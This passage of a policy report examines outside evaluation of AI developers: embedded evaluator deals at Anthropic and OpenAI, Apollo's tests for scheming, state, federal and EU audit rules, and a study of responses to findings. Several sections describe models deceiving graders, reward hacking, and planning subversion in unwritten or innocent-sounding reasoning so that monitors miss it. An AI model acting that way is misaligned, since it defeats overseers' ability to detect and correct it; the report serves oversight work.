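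The new terms were a real change. METR's review, published five days later, still followed the old terms, including the veto, and Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report.

Anthropic also named SecureBio, which has tested models with their safeguards removed, as an evaluator. Anthropic was in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

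### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. It said the evaluators would have "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needed. Mowshowitz (2026) describes much of the announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

The table compares the two companies' arrangements. "Not settled" means the company described the matter as still open. A dash means the term is not given here, though the parties may have published it.

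| Developer and evaluator | Scope | Duration | Access | Payment | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | First assessment 12 August to 29 October; Amodei promised a continuing arrangement | Since October, close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | None, apart from free model use | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can disclose that it did |
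| Anthropic and Accenture | Red teaming, alignment, safeguards | Investment planned over five years | Employee-like in principle; details not settled | Anthropic pays | Not settled |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | — | — | — | — | — |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models subvert their controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | — | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential material, and Apollo can explain the effect |
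| OpenAI and Goodfire | Models' internal computations during training | — | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | — | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some for the public |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of monitors, agreed provisionally | — | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | None, under METR's general policy | — |
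| OpenAI and Transluce | — | — | — | — | — |

Goodfire's job is the least like a check on OpenAI. It specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer, and it will mostly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which at least suggests the firm isn't desperate to please OpenAI.

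METR has more freedom. Its first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good results. OpenAI specified the run, but METR can decide what to look for in it and change its searches as it learns more. The largest run is a sensible place to start, and choosing by size would have made it harder for OpenAI to pick a flattering one. METR could still miss problems in smaller runs, where a company may try out riskier methods.

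### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research has sent six people to OpenAI for four months to look for signs of scheming, which means that a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. For this assessment Apollo has narrowed the question to whether models ever try to subvert the methods that align and control them or their successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely:

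1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models never attempted subversion while the company used them internally.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, somebody would detect it.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised to give Apollo selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of changes to the training, test results, monitoring systems, and the behaviour those systems had flagged. It also promised conversations with researchers who could explain the material, and computing power for Apollo's own tests. Apollo plans one report on the first claim and another on the remaining three.

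Apollo can test the claim about training by looking for tasks on which a model could score well by deceiving its grader, then checking whether later checkpoints deceived it more often. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives good reason to look, citing earlier work with OpenAI which found that models can increasingly put a grader's preferences above users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues. The results depend heavily on who selects the material. Charnock and colleagues suggest testing a random sample of training tasks, which is harder for a developer to bias than a set it has chosen. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack had shown how incomplete a company's first batch of evidence can be.

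To assess the second claim, Apollo can use OpenAI's test results and run its own tests. A model that does nothing wrong in them may be well behaved, or it may have recognized the test. Tests can also miss a lot even when a model isn't deliberately concealing anything. Charnock and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment with a model called "Hacker-Opus", which had a strong tendency to pursue rewards. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in it, but it readily joined a simulation of the Hugging Face attack.

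Testing the third claim requires records of what models did at work. One confirmed attempt would disprove it, but a clean record is evidence only about the activity that OpenAI recorded and checked. If the monitors covered 80% of agents, for example, clean reports would provide no evidence about the other 20%. Apollo would have to establish the coverage first and then measure how often the monitors fail to flag bad behaviour in the activity they cover.

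That makes the fourth claim the most important one. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on models writing down their reasoning. A model that plans subversion without writing it down, or in words that sound innocent, could leave records that show nothing wrong, and the evidence for the second and third claims would then be much weaker. Apollo can test whether monitors catch examples of deceptive reasoning, but it has to think of the examples, and a model might use wording that nobody thought to try.

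Apollo's conclusions could therefore be strongest about how OpenAI trained its models and weakest about what the models concealed. Apollo has the right to report this limitation, and each report will include the questions it couldn't answer. Apollo can also explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

### The rule on what employees say

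Employees can direct an evaluator to records she would not have known to ask for, but Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits how Apollo can use what they tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo's assessors that her team switched off a monitor for a week. If OpenAI has approved her as a contact, they can continue the conversation. If she isn't an approved contact and approached Apollo herself, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.

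Apollo then has two ways to publish what the engineer told it. OpenAI can formally attest that it is true, or Apollo can establish it independently, for example by finding a week missing from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that it declined and how this limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

There is a reasonable case for the attestation rule. The engineer may have misunderstood, or the team may have been running a second monitor she didn't know about. A formal statement is also more useful than a lunchtime remark because it commits the company to an account that later evidence could contradict.

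The approval rule is harder to defend. Charnock and colleagues note that staff may tell onsite reviewers about concerns they have not raised with management. An engineer with such concerns will probably hesitate to share them if the assessor has to involve the company first. California's whistleblower law would not clearly protect her either, because it does not list outside assessors among the recipients of protected disclosures.

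### How far OpenAI's terms fall short of the pledge

Safety researchers compared these conditions with Altman's promise as soon as OpenAI announced them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' scope was very narrow and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's Slack, where staff message each other. She said to imagine being an "employee" with no Slack and only approved colleagues to talk to.

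The complaint about Slack matters because messages show what people knew and said at the time. An assessor reading transcripts from before the Hugging Face attack would learn what the agents did, but she would need the staff's messages, or a very candid interview, to learn why nobody acted on the early warnings.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

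Ahmad's description is probably accurate, since few outsiders have been able to study a frontier training run. But the lack of an industry standard doesn't resolve the main complaint, because Altman set a standard himself when he said "employee-like", and an OpenAI employee doesn't need to notify the company before a colleague tells her something. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He welcomes the programme, which nobody forced on OpenAI, but suspects it is backing away from the stronger promise.

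In September, Apollo argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. In November, it was careful to describe its work at OpenAI as a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, with "scoped rules of access".

### Seven choices in the design of an assessment

Critics of the two companies need something more precise than "employee-like" to measure them against. The AI Evaluator Forum has endorsed embedded assessments and published minimum conditions for making them credible. Charnock and colleagues go through seven choices that a developer and an evaluator have to make:

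- which systems and practices to examine
- how to gather information
- how long to stay
- when the assessment takes place
- what terms govern it
- what the public learns
- whom the evaluators can alert if they find something serious.

They propose that evaluators start with three subjects: how a company monitors its internal agents, what it stops those agents from doing, and whether its models are aligned. Anthropic has opened its monitoring to METR and assigned alignment work to Accenture, while OpenAI's assessors are looking at alignment and monitoring. The controls on agents, such as their passwords and the isolation of their test environments, have been tested least. Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had tested them, although those were the controls that failed in July.

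The paper's standard is that evaluators get the same information as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and that a developer gives a specific reason if it refuses a request. METR's access at Anthropic since October appears close to this standard, while Apollo's at OpenAI falls well short. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models during its first big assessment, which began a month before the pledges.

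Assessments should also be continuous, because models and monitors change so fast that a review is soon out of date. Amodei committed Anthropic to a continuing arrangement. Apollo's arrangement at OpenAI has a fixed term of four months, which is weaker than even the paper's stopgap of repeated reviews of flexible length, with extra reviews after incidents. Unannounced inspections are the strongest option for timing, but neither company is known to have accepted them.

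Anthropic compares less favourably on publication. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, with a narrow right to redact sensitive information. Anthropic can redact anything non-public from METR's reports, and nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo rules out redactions made just because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI can still redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, so Apollo's protection will depend on what OpenAI calls confidential.

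The last choice is how to respond when an evaluator finds something alarming. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends making a senior employee responsible for the response and taking unresolved problems to an oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. It says that the worst cases should eventually be reported to a government body, and that the company should publish which recommendations it will adopt. A right to publish does not give an evaluator any of these protections. The paper warns that the assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

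### Why developers want tight terms

Developers have reasons to be cautious. An evaluator working in their offices may overhear plans unrelated to her assessment, and the methods behind a training run are very valuable to a competitor. She could also become a witness, and a court could order the company to hand over her report. After a data breach at Capital One, an American bank, a court ordered the bank to hand over the report its security consultant had written.

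Other industries have found ways to manage the risk to secrets. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its inspectors get a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems. Some American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. With a similar waiting period, an embedded evaluator could pose less risk to trade secrets than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a competitor the day after leaving. Working onsite can also be safer than remote testing because the company doesn't have to send powerful access keys over the internet.

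Charnock and colleagues suggest that one protection could be an exit clause letting a developer withdraw from an assessment before the findings come out. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would go too far. It would bring back the veto that Anthropic has just given up, and the public would mostly hear about the assessments that went well.

The legal risks are harder to remove. A developer that invites evaluators in may create evidence against itself, a risk it can avoid by keeping them out. Charnock and colleagues warn that as long as assessments are voluntary, this could discourage companies from offering them or from giving evaluators much access.

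### What METR found at Anthropic

By early December, METR's study of Anthropic's research was the main published result from the new arrangements. OpenAI's assessors had just started, and Apollo's four months run until about mid-March 2027.

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's models. If AI helps build a better AI, which then helps build the next one even faster, everyone else has less time to notice problems and respond. Over eleven weeks, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

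The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different reasonable ways of doing the calculation, and including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR says this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR's overall estimate was about twice the old rate for well-specified tasks, though it said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

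METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it said this estimate was very uncertain. It was more confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR could check how much computing power Anthropic used for training and how its unreleased models performed. Outsiders can't see either, though they can see many of the benchmark scores for released models.

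Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The company told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. An outside expert might well interpret that material differently from METR, but can't examine it.

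News coverage also left out some of METR's caveats. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate covered capabilities on well-specified tasks, which may not carry over to messier work.

The access also made it possible to compare what Anthropic wrote privately with what it published. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. The private report's central estimate was just under twofold, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above twofold plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private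 indicators.

A reader of the public sentence would not have guessed that the estimate was so close to two, though the sentence was not false and Anthropic thought the estimate could be too high or too low. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. They disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it. An evaluator without the private report would have had much less evidence for that judgment.

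Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

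## Audits promised at the White House and required by law

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to let evaluators into their offices, and either company can let its agreements lapse. During 2026, six companies promised President Donald Trump that they would hire outside auditors, and Illinois passed a law that will require the largest developers to do so every year. The European Union already had a rule on outside evaluators. All three let developers choose who checks them, and the developers normally pay for the checks. Economists tested that arrangement on factories in India and found that most of the auditors' favorable findings about pollution were false.

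### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign.

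The accord is two pages long and commits each company to four things:

1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

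If the company behind the imaginary chatbot had signed, its filter against poison recipes would be one of the controls. The internal team would check that the filter worked and that somebody had read the red teamer's report about the novelist trick. The outside auditor would check both the filter and the team, and the directors would make sure the company fixed whatever was wrong.

The accord had no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which the White House announced on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting.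 The schedule does not include a deadline for completing an audit.

The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before they need any standards to audit against. That gives an auditor time to prepare, but it also tempts companies to have the auditor help write the standards and then judge its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about evaluators who helped design the controls they review. She runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in strict qualifications for auditors, but she is right in her main complaint that the accord doesn't define who may do an audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. As a result, two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

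The accord doesn't provide for penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have a motive to expose each other's failures, but they would have little information to use, because the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board and the company has no duty to publish anything. Without breaking the promise, the directors could learn that the poison filter fails one time in ten, order a repair and tell nobody.

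In NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. According to the report, the companies were already taking some of the promised steps, or had promised them before.

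The best argument for the accord is speed. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a stopgap for a federal law that Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. If the companies meet their deadline, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires any. Zuckerberg called the accord a start, and its text leaves open whether the four steps will become law. The deadline also means that reporters and investors can ask each company in January whom it hired and on what terms.

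### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had laws requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois went further than both by requiring an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

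The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly audit for developers that meet two conditions. The developer must have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and must have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first meets both conditions, whichever is later. The revenue condition exempts small companies, but a rich company could also be exempt if it finds a way to build an equally dangerous model with less computing.

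The auditor mainly checks the company against a plan that the company wrote. Each large developer has to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten topics, including how it decides that a model's abilities could be catastrophic, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles the risks of models that only its own staff use. Illinois chooses the topics, but the company decides what the framework says about them. If the maker of the imaginary chatbot raised its limit for dangerous answers from 2 percent to 20 percent, it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but an auditor could still find it in full compliance.

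The same part of the act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has to consider whether the company's public account is accurate. METR's comparison of Anthropic's private and public risk reports is a good example of the work this would involve. The auditor must also give a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority.

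The act's independence rules are stricter than the accord's. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make any payment depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a commercial relationship like Accenture's with Anthropic would disqualify an auditor. The developer still picks and pays the auditor, and decides whether to hire it again the next year.

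The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs. To protect trade secrets or security, the developer can make the auditor read them on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and even note-taking. These limits are understandable for model weights or training methods. If a company applied them to ordinary test records, the auditor would struggle to document its findings.

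The full report goes to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. These officials can request access to the report, but the act lets the developer redact that version too. The attorney general may therefore have to decide whether to sue a company using a report the company has redacted.

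Illinois at least sets narrower grounds for redaction than METR's agreement with Anthropic, which permits redaction of anything non-public. A developer may remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information.

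A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish the report, makes a forbidden false statement or breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty, capped at $1 million the first time and at $3 million for each later violation. For the smallest company that the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is trivial. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and the state can't use the act to stop a release. The act doesn't penalize auditors for bad audits.

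An unfavorable report could still harm a company more than the fine, because a senior auditor would have signed it and customers, insurers and plaintiffs in other lawsuits could read the published version. The harm would depend on how much of the report is redacted.

Federal policy is the biggest threat to the Illinois law. The state enacted it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, the audit requirement may leave the law more exposed to a federal challenge than those in California and New York, which the administration had not challenged. Developers can instead comply by following a federal standard that Illinois has approved, but that standard would have to require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. The White House accord would almost certainly not qualify, because it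 doesn't require anything.

### Outside evaluators under the EU's code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", its term for certain large-scale harms. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

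Under the code, a developer has to test a model for systemic risks before release. With two exceptions, it also has to appoint qualified independent outsiders to test the model, but they don't have to audit the company.

One exemption covers a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The new model must not score higher on the relevant benchmarks, and the developer must not know of any difference in its design, abilities or safeguards that could raise the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of last year's chatbot might well qualify. The exemption saves scarce evaluators from repeating work, but the developer makes the comparison, and the benchmarks may miss whatever is new about the model.

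The other exception applies when the developer can't find qualified evaluators. It has to start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If it finds none, it can go ahead, but it has to treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organizations can do this work, so the exception could matter a good deal. A developer that offers evaluators poor terms or too little time will also find it easier to report that none were available.

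The code also contains a limited version of the safe harbour that researchers asked for in 2024. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also promise not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators for their tests or for publishing the results, if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as leaving users' data alone. A signatory generally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. The promise covers evaluators the company has accepted under its own published criteria, so someone like Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney banned, might still not be protected.

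Developers send their risk assessments to the Commission's AI Office, along with any outside evaluations that confidentiality agreements allow them to share. The public gets only a summary, and only when one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

Developers' duties under the AI Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. During that first year, the AI Office told signatories that it would treat them as acting in good faith even if they had not carried out every commitment. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $10 billion could be fined $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

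These are the strongest powers any government has over whether developers let outsiders in, but by early December the Commission had held them for only four months. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also fine developers only for breaking the AI Act, not the code, so a developer that skipped an outside evaluation could still argue that it had met its legal duty another way.

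### One safety claim at two levels of assurance

An audit could comply with any of these rules and still leave readers unsure how far to trust it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four assurance levels based on how much the auditor has to take on the company's word.

The imaginary company claims that it tested every version of its chatbot and released none that gave dangerous help on more than 2 percent of the questions. An auditor could reach the same verdict on this claim at the lowest level and at the highest, but the verdict would mean something different at each level.

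| | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A few weeks | Continuous |
| Evidence | Mostly what the company chooses to provide | Records, staff and computers that the auditor can check for itself |
| What the company could hide | A failed test or a whole version | Nothing important to the claim |
| Meaning of a clean verdict | The claim is true if the evidence is complete and genuine | The claim is true even if the company tried to deceive the auditor |

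At the lowest level, the company gives the auditor test records for twelve versions, all with scores under 2 percent. She interviews the head of testing and reruns the questions on the current version, which gives dangerous help on 1.3 percent of them. She concludes that the evidence supports the claim. But she has no way to learn about a thirteenth version that failed its test and went to three large customers anyway.

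To rule that out at the highest level, she would need to find versions that the company hadn't mentioned. She might compare the list of versions with records of the company's computer use and with its customer traffic, visit without notice, and let employees speak to her in private. She would also have to check that nobody had altered the records, which was a serious worry in the Hugging Face investigation. Brundage and colleagues intend this level to provide the sort of assurance that rival countries would want before relying on a treaty.

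Their near-term goal for the leading developers is the second level, at which auditors get more access and rely less on the company's word. An Illinois audit might reach that level if auditors fully use their right to see everything they reasonably need. The White House accord sets no minimum level, so an audit based almost entirely on the company's word would satisfy it.

### Licensed verification organisations

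Illinois requires auditors to be competent but does not license them. Several other states have begun by working out who should be allowed to check AI systems, before requiring anyone to hire a checker. Most of these states have taken up a proposal for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that a government licenses to test AI systems and the companies behind them.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has described the proposal in an announcement from Fathom, which promotes it. The government decides what outcomes it wants, licensed experts verify whether a system achieves them, and companies volunteer for verification for the benefits it brings. For the imaginary chatbot, a state might require that it not give usable help with making poison. A state agency would license several organizations, each with its own plan for testing this, and the company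 would choose one and give it access to its systems. If the chatbot passed, the company might get a seal to show its customers, or some protection in court, which an early draft of California's law offered. If chatbots with the seal kept giving out poison recipes, the agency could revoke the license of the organization that tested them.

If outside verifiers test the models, legislators don't have to write technical tests into a statute, where they would soon be out of date. The state needs only enough experts to judge the verifiers, fewer than it would need to test every model itself. But if companies choose their verifiers, the verifiers may compete to be lenient, and the agency overseeing them might notice only after something had gone wrong.

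Virginia acted first. Fathom (2026) reported that Governor Abigail Spanberger signed a law in April 2026 requiring the state's technology commission to study the idea. The Virginia General Assembly asked for recommendations by 1 November, including on whether licensing is feasible. An earlier version of the bill would have introduced licensing without a study first and required each organisation to submit a detailed plan to the state's information technology agency. Connecticut's legislature then passed a bill for a pilot programme, which the state's consumer protection department would run.

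California has gone furthest. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that create a framework for verification organisations and a state registry for AI auditors, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to start certifying the organisations, according to California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. AB 1405 requires the registry by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains.

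OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that California would create its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still taking shape. That is a fair worry for auditors who work in several states, though the White House accord shows that there is little in the way of a national standard to wait for. The laws also leave an obvious gap, because California will control who can audit AI developers but, unlike Illinois, doesn't require developers to be audited. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the work in California, Illinois and Virginia as groundwork. That is about right, since none of these states will have a working system before 2028.

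### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required environmental audits by licensed auditors since the 1990s. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor measured the factory's emissions and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator, which could shut down the worst offenders. The factory picked the auditor and paid the fee.

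Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the regulator for two years on a randomised trial of 473 factories. The 240 factories in the control group kept hiring auditors as before. For the other 233, the researchers changed the rules:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
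- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, large enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Other technical staff went back to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

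Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more truthfully for the factories that the researchers had assigned to them than for the factories that had hired them. This is the most useful result for anyone designing AI audits, because it shows that these licensed auditors knew how to measure pollution and that choosing more honest or more skilled people would not have been enough.

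The factories' average emissions then fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount, and most of the reduction came from the factories that had polluted most. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for its audits.

Illinois has dealt with the crudest form of the problem by banning payments that depend on the audit's result. But an auditor still has an incentive to be lenient if she expects to lose next year's contract over a strict report. Licensed verification organisations would have the same incentive if developers chose among them, and licensing did little to restrain the auditors in Gujarat.

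The researchers changed several things at once, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from who paid the auditors and how much from the repeat visits, the higher fees or the bonuses. A state that set up a central fund for AI audits and did nothing else might get a much smaller effect.

Pollution is also easier to measure. Two inspectors at the same chimney can take the same reading and compare it with a legal limit. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted the model's cheating, so a disagreement between two AI auditors wouldn't show that either was dishonest. Repeat checks would work better for the simpler factual questions in an audit, such as whether the chatbot's maker tested all twelve versions.

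Random assignment also needs enough auditors. Gujarat had enough to spread over hundreds of factories, but only a handful of organizations can evaluate a frontier model, and most already have some relationship with the companies they would be checking. If a lottery included four evaluators and two had to withdraw because of conflicts of interest, the developer would have almost as much influence as it does now.

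The trial also didn't test the pressure on an evaluator such as METR, which takes no fees but depends on developers for access. If a public body assigned evaluators and the law guaranteed their access, a developer couldn't punish a critical evaluator by withholding future contracts or access.

Illinois already has part of what it needs to pay auditors centrally, because its emergency management agency will charge every large developer a share of the cost of running the act. Legislators could let the agency collect the auditors' fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. The companies that signed the White House accord could set up a pool without waiting for a law, since they have agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. Anthropic has said it would prefer a pooled fund to paying its evaluators directly, and it and the other five signatories each need to hire an auditor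 by the end of December.

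## Whether companies act on what outsiders find

A developer that hires an auditor or lets METR into its offices doesn't have to fix what they find. For a study published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler searched the public record for developers' responses to outside evaluations of frontier models. Of the 179 findings they judged to be of significant risk, companies had documented no adequate response to 154, or 86.0 percent.

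A company can repair a fault without telling anyone, so the share of findings that companies ignored could be much lower than 86 percent.

### How 1,120 findings became 179

The paper starts with 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identifies 1,120 distinct findings in them, about two and a half per report, and keeps the 211 that a particular company could be expected to answer.

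Each of the 211 findings had to be adverse, rest on empirical evidence and concern an identifiable model or developer. It also had to describe something that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. The red teamer's discovery that the imaginary chatbot gives poison recipes to novelists would qualify. An essay arguing that chatbots in general might help poisoners would not, nor would a test in which the chatbot refused every request.

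The study holds companies to their own frameworks, which makes it hard for them to complain that the standard is somebody else's. This also mostly limits the study to the dangers that companies have chosen to write about. Safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risks, so a finding about bias or privacy would often fall outside them. Developers also sometimes change their frameworks without disclosing it, and *Silent Revision* (2026) attempts to measure those changes.

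Finally, the authors applied criteria for significant risk, which 179 of the 211 findings met. They had set these criteria beforehand, so they couldn't adjust them after seeing which findings the companies had answered.

| Group of findings | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | 19% of all findings |
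| Findings of significant risk | 179 | 85% of the 211 |
| Significant findings without an adequate documented response | 154 | 86% of the 179 |
| Significant findings with one | 25 | 14% of the 179 |

### What counted as a response

The study required a specific mitigation proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and explicitly attribute it.

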